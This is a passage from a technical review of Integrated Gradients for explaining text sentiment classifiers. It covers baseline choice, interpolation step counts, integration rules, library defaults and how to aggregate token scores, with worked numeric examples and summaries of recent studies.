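| acting | 1 | 1.35 | 0.121 | 0.196 |
| Total | 4 | 5.39 | 0.482 | 0.782 |

The probability scores now add up to 0.982 − 0.2 = 0.782 instead of 0.482. Completeness holds in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The extra 0.3 is the difference between 0.2 and 0.5, and the words receive it because they are less negative than padding. Even "plot", which adds nothing to the logit, gets a positive score.

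The effect is worse for lukewarm reviews. If the model gives a review a probability of 0.3, the scores add up to −0.2 from a neutral baseline but to +0.1 from the padding baseline. A reader would see more praise than complaint in a review that the model classifies as negative. The distortion also depends on length, because a longer review needs more padding tokens, and eight of them would lower the baseline's probability to 0.06. Users should therefore report the baseline's output next to the scores and check it at several text lengths.

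A baseline output of 0.2 can be correct. If 80% of the training reviews were negative, a model with no information about a text should output a 0.2 probability of positive sentiment. IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so models trained on them should output 0.5 for the baseline.

### Six candidates

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of length zero corresponds to complete unimportance. They also conceded that this vector, unlike a black image, is not a valid input, since no token has it as its embedding. Another objection is that BERT adds a position embedding to each word embedding. Adding a fixed vector to every word embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding would leave BERT's output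 unchanged for every text, but the zero word embedding would then give the model a different baseline input. Zero is therefore a sensible baseline only if training has placed unimportant words near it, which a user can check by comparing vector lengths.

Seldon's transformer tutorial uses the padding token as the baseline because it has a row in the embedding table and seems to carry no meaning, since it only fills short texts up to a common length. However, its embedding may not have a neutral effect when the token replaces a word. Transformers normally receive an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that makes the network ignore padding, so the network can finish training without ever using that embedding.

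The mask token more plausibly represents missing information, because BERT and similar models are trained to predict the words it replaces. However, BERT's pretraining hides only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a review made up entirely of mask tokens is very unlike its training data. Fine-tuning on labelled reviews usually involves no mask tokens, and many LSTMs and text generators don't have one.

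In a model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the unknown token appears often in real reviews, and the model learns to handle a word whose identity is missing. However, rare words are not a neutral sample. If they are often the names of admired directors, the unknown token becomes associated with positive sentiment. Tokenisers that split rare words into pieces seldom produce the unknown token, so its embedding gets little training.

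The average of all embeddings lies in the middle of the vocabulary and shifts with the embedding table, so the objection about the position of zero does not apply. But it matches no word, counts a rare word fragment as heavily as "the", and can be far from neutral. If the toy vocabulary consisted of just "dull", "plot", "superb" and "acting", the average embedding would be (0.75, −0.5), which adds 1 to the logit. Four copies give a logit of 4, the same as the review, so the logit scores become −3, −1, 4 and 0, which add up to 0. "Acting" drops to 0 because it is exactly as positive as the average word. These scores compare each word with a typical word, which is reasonable but different from comparing it with a neutral input.

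The last candidate is a maximum-entropy input, which the user finds by searching for embeddings that leave the classifier as uncertain as possible. With two classes, this means a probability of 0.5. However, many inputs meet this condition, including some full of content. In the model for "warm funny but slow", the zero baseline and a baseline of four tokens, each with embedding (1.25, 0.5), both have a logit of 0. The four tokens have a praise total of 5, well past the ceiling, and a complaint total of 2, which cancels the effect of the praise.

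| Token | Zero baseline | Baseline of balanced praise and complaint |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 1.5 | 1 |
| funny | 2.0 | 1 |
| but | −0.5 | 0 |
| slow | −2.0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

From the second baseline, praise stays above the ceiling along the whole line, so its gradient is always 0. "Warm" and "funny" score 1 each only because they contain no complaint, while the baseline tokens they replace do. Sundararajan and colleagues warned of this kind of problem, noting that a specially altered image can score zero for "elephant" and still be full of content that shows up in the attributions. Their second requirement is therefore that the baseline contain no signal.

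Liu and colleagues also show that the zero-score rule does not pick out a single baseline, using the polynomial x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. Their example has only one feature, so by completeness that feature gets the same attribution from all three baselines. The choice of baseline matters when several features share the total, as in the table above. To avoid relying on a single baseline, they average the attributions over many baselines, each of which keeps a random part of the input and replaces the rest with a default value. They tested this method on mazes and images, not on text, and it still requires choosing a default value.

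### What must stay fixed

The baseline should differ from the text only in its words. BERT-type models place a start marker before the text and an end marker after it, and many classifiers base their decision on the vector at the start marker. For their translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues set all embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers, and Seldon also keeps the markers. The markers then score exactly 0, and the word scores add up to the whole change in output. If the markers changed too, they would receive part of that total.

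Seldon's code also treats the unknown token as a marker to keep in the baseline. The tutorial's IMDB reviews have a limited vocabulary, so this token replaces many real words. These all score 0 regardless of how they affect the prediction, and their influence is included in the baseline's output instead.

The baseline should have as many tokens as the text, with the same position embeddings. A transformer uses these embeddings to tell "not good, just long" from "good, just not long". If the baseline sets them to zero along with the word embeddings, the score for "superb" in third position mixes the effect of the word with the effect of its position.

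Every point on the line should use the original text's attention mask. If a program computed a new mask from a baseline made of padding, the network would ignore every word position, so the gradients and scores there would be 0. A milder error is to use the original mask along the line but a new one when computing the baseline's output for the completeness check. The scores are then correct, but the check uses the wrong baseline output.

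### Which vector to interpolate, and a trap in layer normalisation

A DistilBERT-type model looks up the word embedding, adds the position embedding, and passes the sum through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Interpolation can take place before or after these steps. Seldon interpolates the output of the whole embedding layer, after normalisation. The tokens have not yet mixed at that stage, so a marker's vector is the same in the baseline and the text, whereas one layer later attention has blended the words into it. However, the average of two normalised vectors is usually shorter than either of them, so at the halfway points the later layers receive smaller vectors than they normally would.

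Interpolating before normalisation is fine if only the word embedding changes, because the position embedding remains in the sum. The trap opens when the whole sum shrinks towards zero. What follows is a derivation from the formula for layer normalisation, not a reported finding. To avoid dividing by zero, software divides by √(variance + ε), with a small constant ε. If the full vector has a standard deviation of 1, the vector at position α has a standard deviation of α, and normalisation stretches it back to α / √(α² + ε). With ε = 0.00001, a common default, this gives:

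| α | Standard deviation before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.953 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.988 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

Nearly all of the change happens in the first hundredth of the line. After that, the rest of the network receives almost the same vector, and the gradient along the line is close to 0.

Suppose the output rises by 4 in proportion to the last column. Summing over 50 evenly spaced points from α = 0.02 to α = 1 gives a total attribution of 0.12, which misses 97% of the rise. Summing from α = 0 to α = 0.98 instead gives about 25, because the gradient at α = 0 is so steep that this single point inflates the total. The completeness gap reveals the error in both cases, while the shaded text could look normal.

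BERT's usual ε is far smaller, 10⁻¹², so the change takes place before α reaches 0.00001, and even a thousand evenly spaced steps would miss it. A fine enough sum would give the correct total, but every score would depend on how the network behaves at inputs that are practically zero. It is better to leave the position embeddings in place, interpolate after normalisation, or use a real token as the baseline.

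### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four of these baselines on a RoBERTa model that scores texts for agency, meaning a focus on setting and reaching goals. They used 4,735 tweets, film-review sentences and personal stories, with 300 interpolation steps, and kept the start, end and padding tokens fixed. One test deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how much the output changed. Another kept only those words and measured how much of the output remained.

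| Baseline | Word-removal tests | Output at the baseline | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Among the best | Closest to zero at most lengths | Small |
| Mask token | Worst | Steady, but always above the zero baseline's | Smallest |
| Padding token | Among the best | High for very short and long texts | Among the largest |
| Average embedding | Among the best | Highest for long texts | Among the largest |

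Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline. They describe the baseline's effect on the removal tests as weak, though the mask token's last place was statistically significant. The mask token also had the smallest completeness gap, so scores that add up accurately can still be worse at finding the words that matter. Their model measures agency rather than sentiment, but its output has a natural neutral point at zero, as a logit difference does, so their comparison of baseline outputs applies to sentiment models better than it would if the output were a probability. The planted-shortcut tests also compared baselines on text, measuring precision separately for each, and Joseph Enguehard compared mask with padding for his own variant of the method.

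In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for using the mask token as the baseline in a model whose training suits it. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to restore texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens have been replaced with the mask token. Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, it is therefore trained on texts that are almost entirely masked. They conclude that the mask token is a learned representation of missing information, and that autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time from left to right, have no equivalent. In their view, those models are never trained to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information.

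The argument is convincing for the two ends of the interpolation path. Madsen and colleagues also claim that the model was trained on the states in between, which is harder to accept because a token in training is either hidden or visible, never a blend of 50% mask token and 50% "superb". They don't compare the mask token with other baselines, and the RoBERTa result is a reason to do so. Their suggestion to hide some words during fine-tuning may be more useful to someone building a sentiment classifier. This trains the classifier on the baseline, but it also changes the model being explained.

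Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined the problems an all-zero baseline causes in autoregressive models. When Llama 3.2 predicts "liberal" in their example, the plain gradient highlights "Columbia" earlier in the text, but Integrated Gradients gives large scores to the opening tokens instead. They plotted the gradient at separate points on the interpolation path. Near α = 0.01 it was large and concentrated on the first few positions, and further along it was often highest for function words such as "and". They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens regardless of what those tokens are.

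This diagnosis rests on one example with 20 steps and no reported completeness gap. The scoring rule may also have made the distortion look larger. Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, not by the sum of its coordinates. Under that rule, "plot" in "dull plot superb acting", with coordinates of +0.241 and −0.241, would score 0.341 instead of 0. Llama normalises each token's vector before the first attention layer. Where normalisation cancels the effect of scaling, the coordinates of a token's attribution sum to nearly zero. Each coordinate can still be large close to the baseline, because the gradient there grows roughly as 1/α. Scoring by length would then give interpolation points near the baseline more weight than scoring by sum. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

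Liu and colleagues' larger experiment gave more mixed results than the example. They removed the highest-scoring tokens in six models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct token. Integrated Gradients did clearly worse than gradient times input in six of the twelve settings. In five others, including all four that involved Qwen models, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. In the last, translation with the larger Gemma model, Integrated Gradients had the best result of any method. However, the experiment removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, which gave the models the same kind of unfamiliar input as the baseline under criticism. When Liu and colleagues used padding embeddings instead, Integrated Gradients no longer had the best result in the Gemma setting.

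Neither task is sentiment classification, and the Qwen results suggest that the damage depends on the model. A user can check for it by summing each token's scores separately over each tenth of the line. If most of the total comes from the first tenth, and most of that goes to the opening tokens, the zero baseline is a poor choice for that classifier.

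## Choosing the number of interpolation steps

The model, the output and the baseline together determine the exact Integrated Gradients scores of a text. A program can't evaluate the gradient at every point of the line, however, so it picks a limited number of points and replaces the integral with a weighted sum:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Σₖ wₖ × ∂F(x′ + αₖ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Each position αₖ requires one gradient evaluation, and the weight wₖ determines how much that gradient counts in the sum. The number of interpolation steps, m, affects accuracy and computing time but, unlike the baseline, does not change the quantity that the sum approximates. Two people who explain the same output from the same baseline should therefore get the same scores if both choose a large enough m.

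### Four integration rules

Software offers several ways to place the points and weight them.

| Rule | Positions αₖ | Weights wₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Right-endpoint | 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 | 1/m each |
| Midpoint | 1/(2m), 3/(2m), …, 1 − 1/(2m) | 1/m each |
| Trapezoid | 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 (m + 1 points) | 1/m each, but half of that at 0 and 1 |
| Gauss-Legendre | Uneven, closer together near 0 and 1 | Uneven, smaller near 0 and 1 |

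The first three rules are Riemann sums or close variants, which cut the line into m equal pieces and treat the gradient as constant or linear within each piece. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the right-endpoint rule in their 2017 paper. The Gauss-Legendre rule takes its positions from the roots of a Legendre polynomial. With four points, the positions are about 0.07, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.93, and the weights are about 0.17, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.17. With m points, the sum is exact whenever the gradient along the line is a polynomial in α of degree 2m − 1 or less.

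All four rules are exact for a constant gradient. The logit of "dull plot superb acting" rises at a constant rate, so a user who explains the logit needs only one step. Explaining the probability takes more, because the sigmoid flattens along the line. Its exact average slope is 0.1205, and the rules come this close:

| Rule | Average slope | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Right-endpoint, m = 1 | 0.0177 | −85% |
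| Right-endpoint, m = 4 | 0.0911 | −24% |
| Right-endpoint, m = 10 | 0.1088 | −10% |
| Right-endpoint, m = 20 | 0.1147 | −4.8% |
| Trapezoid, m = 4 | 0.1202 | −0.29% |
| Midpoint, m = 4 | 0.1207 | +0.14% |
| Gauss-Legendre, m = 4 | 0.1205 | −0.01% |

Every token's score has the same percentage error as the slope. "Superb" should score 0.603 but scores only 0.456 with four right endpoints.

The right-endpoint rule does badly here because it takes the gradient at the end of each piece, where it is already lower than in the rest of the piece. For a smooth gradient, the error is roughly the gradient at α = 1 minus the gradient at α = 0, divided by 2m, so doubling m halves it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which introduces a variant of the method, plots this pattern for a model with 100 artificial features, but it combines the error of the sum with a second approximation error without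 separating them. The errors of the midpoint and trapezoid rules fall to about a quarter with each doubling of m, again only if the gradient is smooth.

Networks with ReLU units have gradients that jump. In "warm funny but slow", the gradient of the logit for praise drops from 4 to 0 at α = 0.3125. With ten right endpoints, three fall before the drop, which gives an average of 4 × 3/10 = 1.2 instead of 1.25. Six of 20 endpoints and twelve of 40 fall before it, so quadrupling the computation leaves the average at 1.2. In all three cases, "warm" scores 1.44 instead of 1.5, and the four scores add up to 0.84 instead of 1.

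### Defaults in current software

The usual default is 50 steps. The reference pages for Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch (*Integrated Gradients*), and Seldon's Alibi library (*IntegratedGradients*) both list 50 Gauss-Legendre points. The function in TensorFlow's tutorial uses 50 trapezoid intervals, which require 51 gradients. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* documents another trapezoid implementation, with 50 steps in its example. For R, innsight's *IntegratedGradient* gives a default of 50.

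None of these defaults depends on the text or the model. Captum can return the completeness gap for each text, which it calls the convergence delta, but this option is off by default. A user who accepts every default therefore gets scores but no way to tell from the output whether 50 points were enough.

Captum's user guide, *Integrated Gradients*, describes Gauss-Legendre as the rule that "approximates the fastest". This is true for smooth gradients like the one in the table above, but may not be for steep or discontinuous ones.

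Alibi's trapezoid option needs a correction. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods* shows that it places n points from 0 to 1, which leaves n − 1 intervals, but bases the weights on 1/n. The weights then add up to 1 − 1/n instead of 1. With 50 points, every score is 2% smaller than the standard trapezoid rule would make it, even for a linear model. Multiplying the scores by 50/49 removes this error. Alibi's developers copied their integration code from Captum, and tdhook, which also adapted Captum's code, has the same weights. The TensorFlow tutorial doesn't have this problem because it averages neighbouring gradients over m full intervals.

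### More steps can be worse before they are better

Suppose that the output along the line is the sigmoid of 200(α − 0.15). It rises from 0 to 1, and more than 99% of the rise happens between α = 0.12 and α = 0.18. A network could behave like this if a word had no effect until its embedding passed some threshold. The exact total is 1, and right-endpoint sums give:

| m | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|
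| 10 | 0.002 | −100% |
| 20 | 2.50 | +150% |
| 30 | 0.44 | −56% |
| 35 | 0.97 | −2.8% |
| 36 | 0.68 | −32% |
| 50 | 0.86 | −14% |
| 100 | 1.002 | +0.2% |

With ten steps, the nearest points are at 0.1 and 0.2, and both miss the rise. With 20 steps, one point lands at 0.15, where the slope is 50. This slope is applied to a twentieth of the line, so the point adds 50/20 = 2.5 to the sum. The error shrinks permanently only when several points fall inside the steep stretch, as seven do with 100 steps.

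Other rules have the same problem. Ten midpoints also include 0.15 and give a sum of 5. Fifty Gauss-Legendre points, the default in Captum and Alibi, overshoot by about 21%, while 50 right endpoints fall short by 14%. Gauss-Legendre points cluster near the ends of the line and are up to 57% further apart in the middle than evenly spaced points, so they can be less accurate when the output changes abruptly away from the ends.

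### Published guidance and a test on BERT and RoBERTa

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the change in output. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation model, which they described as highly nonlinear. They told developers to check the sum and increase m if it was not close enough to the change in output. In the running example, 20 right endpoints bring the error just below 5%, which fits the low end of the 20 to 300 range. According to TensorFlow's tutorial, an accurate approximation can take thousands of steps.

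Later papers on text mostly used a fixed number of steps. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) list settings from 10 to 1,000 in earlier work on text classification, always chosen for a whole model or dataset. They then measured how the error depends on m for individual texts, which they believed nobody had done before.

They trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, AG News (four topics) and 20 News (twenty topics). They drew 100 texts at random from each dataset's test data and used a maximum-entropy input as the baseline. For each text, they computed the relative error (the completeness gap divided by the change in output from baseline to text). They called the first m with a relative error of 5% or less the "ideal" number of steps, and searched up to m = 1,000.

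This table gives the number of texts, out of 100, that reached 5% within 1,000 steps:

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | 20 News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT-large | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| RoBERTa-base | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| RoBERTa-large | 97 | 99 | 100 |

Most texts needed far fewer steps. For BERT-large on AG News, about 60 of the 100 texts reached 5% relative error within 100 steps. A few of the 100 had errors above 100% at large step counts, and the worst exceeded 700% even with 5,000 steps. The error for a single text could also rise and fall sharply as m grew, as in the steep example.

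Makino and colleagues traced this to narrow peaks in the gradient. They plotted the gradients of one text whose error was largest with 270 steps and smallest with 870. The 870-step grid included a large gradient that the 270-step grid missed. The position and width of such peaks differed between texts, so the number of steps needed did too. Shading the words showed that the errors were concentrated on a few of them. Using the same number of steps for every text is therefore hard to justify, because it wastes computation on most texts and gives some meaningless scores.

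The size of the worst errors is less certain. Relative error is the absolute error divided by the change in output, which can be close to zero. If a sentiment model gives a baseline a probability of 0.50 and a review 0.52, an absolute error of 0.14 in the total is a relative error of 700%. For a review at 0.98, the same error is only 29%. The study doesn't report absolute errors, so its results don't show how far off the words' scores were in the worst cases. Mixed reviews are especially prone to large relative errors, because large positive and negative scores cancel in the total. In "warm funny but slow" with ten steps, the scores of the praise words were off by only 4%, but the total was off by 16%.

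The counts in the table may also be too favourable, because the error can fall within 5% by chance at one m and exceed it again at a larger one. In the steep example, the study's definition would give 35 as the ideal number, since it is the smallest m with an error within 5%, but at 36 the error is back to 32%. A stricter definition would require the error to stay within 5% at every larger m tested. The effect on the counts is unknown, but the sharp swings that Makino and colleagues observed make it a concern.

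The differences between models are small for samples of this size. If 95 of 100 texts converge, the share among all similar texts could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. The SST-2 texts were at most 20 tokens long, so the study gives little guidance on film reviews of several hundred words.

Makino and colleagues also report that the Riemann sum was consistently more accurate than Gauss-Legendre, the opposite of what Captum's guide would lead a user to expect. A Japanese version of the paper, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる* (2024), specifies that the Riemann sum used the right-endpoint rule and plots the comparison for BERT-large. The formulas in the English paper contain errors. The Riemann formula adds up n + 1 gradients with a weight of 1/n each, so for a constant gradient and 100 steps the result would be 1% too high. The Gauss-Legendre formula applies the weight to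 the position on the line instead of the gradient and omits the factor x − x′ from that position, so a program that followed it exactly would not compute Integrated Gradients.

These may only be misprints. The paper refers to Captum, whose code puts the Gauss-Legendre weights in the right place. The result is also possible, as the steep example shows for one case with 50 points. But someone would need to rerun the comparison from code before others rely on it. They should preferably report medians as well as means, because a few texts with errors of several hundred percent can dominate a mean.

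### Step counts in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that the usual default is too low for at least some larger language models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four model families. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness gap hardly changed after about 500 steps. For Qwen, it varied more and shrank more slowly, so the study used 1,000. These step counts were chosen for whole models, and the averages could hide individual texts whose attributions never converged.

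*XU-RS* (2026) instead varied the number of interpolation points across reference inputs. It applied Integrated Gradients to a language model with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, 27.9% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every reference. The figure excludes the earlier runs and checks that led to the final calculation. Nobody ran the uniform calculation for comparison, so the time saved and any loss of accuracy are unknown.

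Some applications need far fewer steps. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used Integrated Gradients to find words that an attacker had swapped to fool a RoBERTa news classifier. The quality of the word ranking levelled off after 25 steps, at 0.645 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A detector that used the scores to flag attacked texts kept improving up to 100 steps. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.803 at 10 steps to 0.839 at 100. A step count that is high enough for ranking words may therefore be too low for a calculation that uses the sizes of their scores.

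*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used only seven steps in its main analysis, which applied the method to components inside a language model instead of to its input words. The study compared how similar the attributions were under different conditions and estimated the difference at 0.10 with three steps, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. It concluded that four steps were enough for a comparable result. The jump from 0.10 to 0.31 shows how much one more step can matter at such low counts, and without a run at, say, 50 steps, there is no evidence that the estimate had converged by seven.

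The number of steps needed also varies widely within a single dataset. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports completeness gaps for ordinary Integrated Gradients on a biological dataset with 6,941 features. The median gap was 0.003, but the largest was more than 200,000 times the smallest.

### Why a small total gap is not enough

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for Riemann sums, the completeness gap (the difference between the change in output and the sum of the computed attributions) equals the integration error of the total attribution. This is because exact attributions sum to the change in output. The gap is therefore a valid check on the total, but it does not limit the errors of individual tokens, which can have opposite signs and cancel.

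Take a model in which "superb" raises the output by 1 and "dull" lowers it by 1, both with the steep curve from before, while "acting" raises it by 1 at a constant rate. The right-endpoint rule gives:

| m | superb | dull | acting | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.50 | −2.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.32 | −1.32 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 1.01 | −1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

At m = 20, two of the three scores are 150% too large, but the gap is zero. The case is artificial, but reviews often combine praise with complaint, and a network that weighs them against each other can easily respond to both at the same point on the line. Errors can also cancel between the coordinates of one token, leaving the token's summed score correct.

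Comparing the scores at m and 2m steps reveals the error in this example, since the score for "superb" drops from 2.50 to 1.32. But this comparison can miss an error that the gap reveals. In "warm funny but slow", the scores at 10, 20 and 40 steps were identical even though they missed 16% of the total, so a user needs both checks.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports both the completeness gap and the correlation between attributions at m and 2m steps for a model of the Earth's weather, using 50 random targets and the 50 with the highest prediction errors. It recommends eight steps for interactive use on a GPU, after finding that the gap still varied considerably at four. Including the worst-predicted cases is good practice that sentiment studies could adopt.

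However, correlation can overstate agreement because it ignores scale. In "dull plot superb acting", the token scores have the ratios −2 : 0 : 5 : 1 at every m. The correlation between the scores from one right-endpoint step and those from two is therefore 1, although their totals are 85% and 49% too small. The largest change in any token's score is a safer measure.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives evidence from a trained image model that the total contribution converges in fewer steps than the individual contributions. It divides the output among routes through the network and tests 8 to 512 steps on 1,012 images of one class. The individual contributions have no known exact values, so the study used the values at 512 steps as a reference. The completeness gap was already below 1% of the change in output at 8 steps. Agreement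 with the reference on which routes mattered most needed more steps, and exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of images at 64 steps. Token scores can also be compared with a reference computed at a high number of steps.

### A stopping procedure for each text

Makino and colleagues suggest starting with a power of two and doubling the number of steps until the error settles, but they leave the details to future work. The version below adds a check on the token scores and a way to handle texts whose results never settle. Its numbers are reasonable starting values for an output measured as a probability, but they are not research findings.

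1. Switch off dropout, the random silencing of units during training. Compute the output at the text and at the baseline with the same attention mask, and call the difference D.
2. Compute the token scores by the trapezoid rule with m = 32, then with m = 64.
3. Record the completeness gap and the largest change in any token's score since the previous m.
4. Accept the scores if the gap is at most 0.01 + 0.05 × |D| and the largest change is at most 0.01 plus 5% of the largest token score, ignoring signs. Otherwise double m and return to step 3.
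5. Give up after m = 2,048. Mark the text as a failure, and save D, the gap and the largest change.

The tolerances have an absolute part and a relative part. For a review with D = 0.48, the permitted gap is 0.034, most of it from the relative part. For a review with D = 0.02, the relative part alone would permit a gap of only 0.001, which could require hundreds of extra steps to remove an error too small to notice. The absolute part raises the limit to 0.011. An absolute part of 0.05 would be more suitable for a logit, which can range over ten units or more.

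In the steep example, the trapezoid rule's errors are +13% at m = 32, −3.7% at 64 and +0.005% at 128. The gap is within tolerance at 64, but the score has changed by 0.16 since m = 32, so the program continues and accepts the scores at 128. "Dull plot superb acting" passes at 64, the earliest possible point. The procedure can still fail if two successive grids miss the same narrow peaks in the gradients of several tokens and these peaks cancel in the total. Someone who needs more certainty can require both conditions to hold for two doublings in a row.

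A gap that levels off well above zero often has a cause that more steps can't fix. Likely causes are dropout that is still on, a baseline output computed with a different mask, or a token that changes between baseline and text but that the program leaves out of the sum. A gap that keeps fluctuating suggests a very narrow peak in the gradient, such as the one that layer normalisation creates near an all-zero vector.

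Researchers should report how many texts fail and keep them in the count. Texts with abrupt gradients may share features such as negation or mixed opinions, so dropping them could bias an average over many reviews.

### Flat stretches of the path

Evenly spaced steps can waste computation when most of the change in output happens early. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured where the change happens in three image classifiers, using 2,500 photographs and 200 right-endpoint steps. For each photograph, they found the point at which the logit of the correct class had completed 90% of its rise from the baseline. On average, this was at α = 0.28 for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19. With 50 even steps, only 14 would fall in the part of the line where nearly all the change in Inception-v3's output takes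 place.

The attributions from the remaining stretch add up to only 10% of the change, by completeness, but Miglani and colleagues found that this flat part strongly affects the scores of individual pixels. They measured the overall size of each part's attributions as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel scores. This size was 2.5 times as large for the flat part as for the steep part in Inception-v3, and more than 1.7 times as large in the other two networks. The pixels in the flat part had sizeable positive and negative gradients that nearly cancelled one another. The completeness gap is a weak check on such a stretch because the errors can cancel as well.

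The attributions from the flat and steep parts also differed in which pixels mattered. Their cosine similarity was between 0.26 and 0.47, where 1 means the attributions are in the same proportions and 0 means they are unrelated. In all three networks, the full attributions were more similar to those from the flat part than to those from the steep part. In these classifiers, Integrated Gradients included many uninformative gradients from saturated regions, which it was meant to avoid.

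In "dull plot superb acting", the flat stretch is harmless. The probability completes 90% of its rise by α = 0.66, and after that every token's gradient shrinks in the same proportion, so the last third of the line contributes 10% of each score. This model's probability depends on a single sum, but a deep network can have large opposing gradients even where its output is steady. Miglani and colleagues tested only images, so it is still unclear how common the problem is in sentiment models.

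They advise users to plot both the output and the size of the gradient along the line. This takes little extra work, since a program already computes the output at each point to get the gradient. The plot shows steep jumps that need more steps, flat stretches with large gradients, and outputs that don't rise steadily. For example, the logit of "warm funny but slow" rises to 3.06 at α = 0.3125, where praise reaches its ceiling, and then falls to 1.

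Split Integrated Gradients, the remedy that Miglani and colleagues propose, keeps only the part of the line before the 90% mark. This makes sense only when the output rises and then stays level. In this review the logit first passes 0.9 at α = 0.09 but later falls. Stopping at that point would give "slow" a score of −0.18 instead of −2.

A less drastic option is to keep the whole straight line and move the sample points along it. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Singhi and Swain (2024) choose sample positions that reduce the error of the sum, and report up to a fourfold reduction in computation in tests on images. This still approximates the same integral, whereas methods that move the points off the line, such as those that follow a path through real word embeddings, define a different one.

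### Cost and batching

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as gradient times input. For the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB, 50 steps require 1.25 million gradient evaluations, and 1,000 steps require 25 million. In *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024), computing attributions with 128 steps for roughly 35,000 images took about nine hours per method and model on a single V100 graphics processor, or around one second per image. The paper's tests of explanation quality showed only marginal gains beyond about 32 steps.

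The points on the line don't depend on one another, so a program can process many of them at once. By default, Captum puts all the steps for all the texts into one batch. With 32 reviews and 50 steps, the batch contains 1,600 inputs, which can exhaust a graphics processor's memory if the reviews are long. Captum's internal_batch_size option splits the work into smaller batches. Alibi limits the batch size to 100 by default, and TensorFlow's tutorial limits it to 32. Apart from tiny rounding differences, batch size doesn't affect the scores, so reducing it is a better way to save memory than reducing m.

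Doubling m takes only m new gradients if the program reuses its earlier ones. The trapezoid points for m = 32 are every second point for m = 64, so the move from 32 to 64 takes 32 new gradients, at the midpoints of the old intervals. The new trapezoid result is the average of the old one and the midpoint sum. In the running example with m = 4, the average of 0.12015 and 0.12068 is 0.12042, the trapezoid result for m = 8. The program has to store only one running result per coordinate. A text that goes all the way to 2,048 steps needs 2,049 gradients in total, about half as many as if the program started afresh at each doubling.

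Almost all Gauss-Legendre points move when m changes, so nearly every gradient must be recomputed. This is a reason to prefer the trapezoid rule when searching for m by doubling, even though Gauss-Legendre is more accurate for smooth gradients. Captum users can still run this search without writing their own integration code by calling the function with 64 steps, then 128, and so on, with the convergence delta switched on. If most texts pass the first check, as the results of Makino and colleagues suggest for short texts, only a minority need extra calls.

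## Turning attributions into one normalised score per word

Integrated Gradients gives one attribution per embedding coordinate, which is too many to read. Seldon's transformer tutorial pads each sentence to 256 tokens, and DistilBERT's embeddings have 768 coordinates, so even a short sentence has 196,608 attributions. To get one score per word, a program combines the attributions within each token, then combines the token scores within each word, and usually rescales the result. A poor choice at any of these steps can give a neutral word a high score or make praise look like complaint, even when the attributions are exact.

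### Sum or norm

A token's score is usually the sum of the attributions for its embedding coordinates, signs included. Seldon computes it this way, as do Makino and colleagues and Captum's film-review tutorial, *IMDB TorchText Interpret*. The token scores still add up to the change in output, because summing by token only groups the terms of the same total.

The alternative is the norm, the Euclidean length of the token's attribution vector: square the coordinates, add them up and take the square root. The two rules give very different results for "dull plot superb acting", here with the logit as the output:

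| Token | Coordinate attributions | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −2, 0 | −2 | 2.00 |
| plot | 2, −2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| superb | 4, 1 | 5 | 4.12 |
| acting | 2, −1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Total | | 4 | 11.19 |

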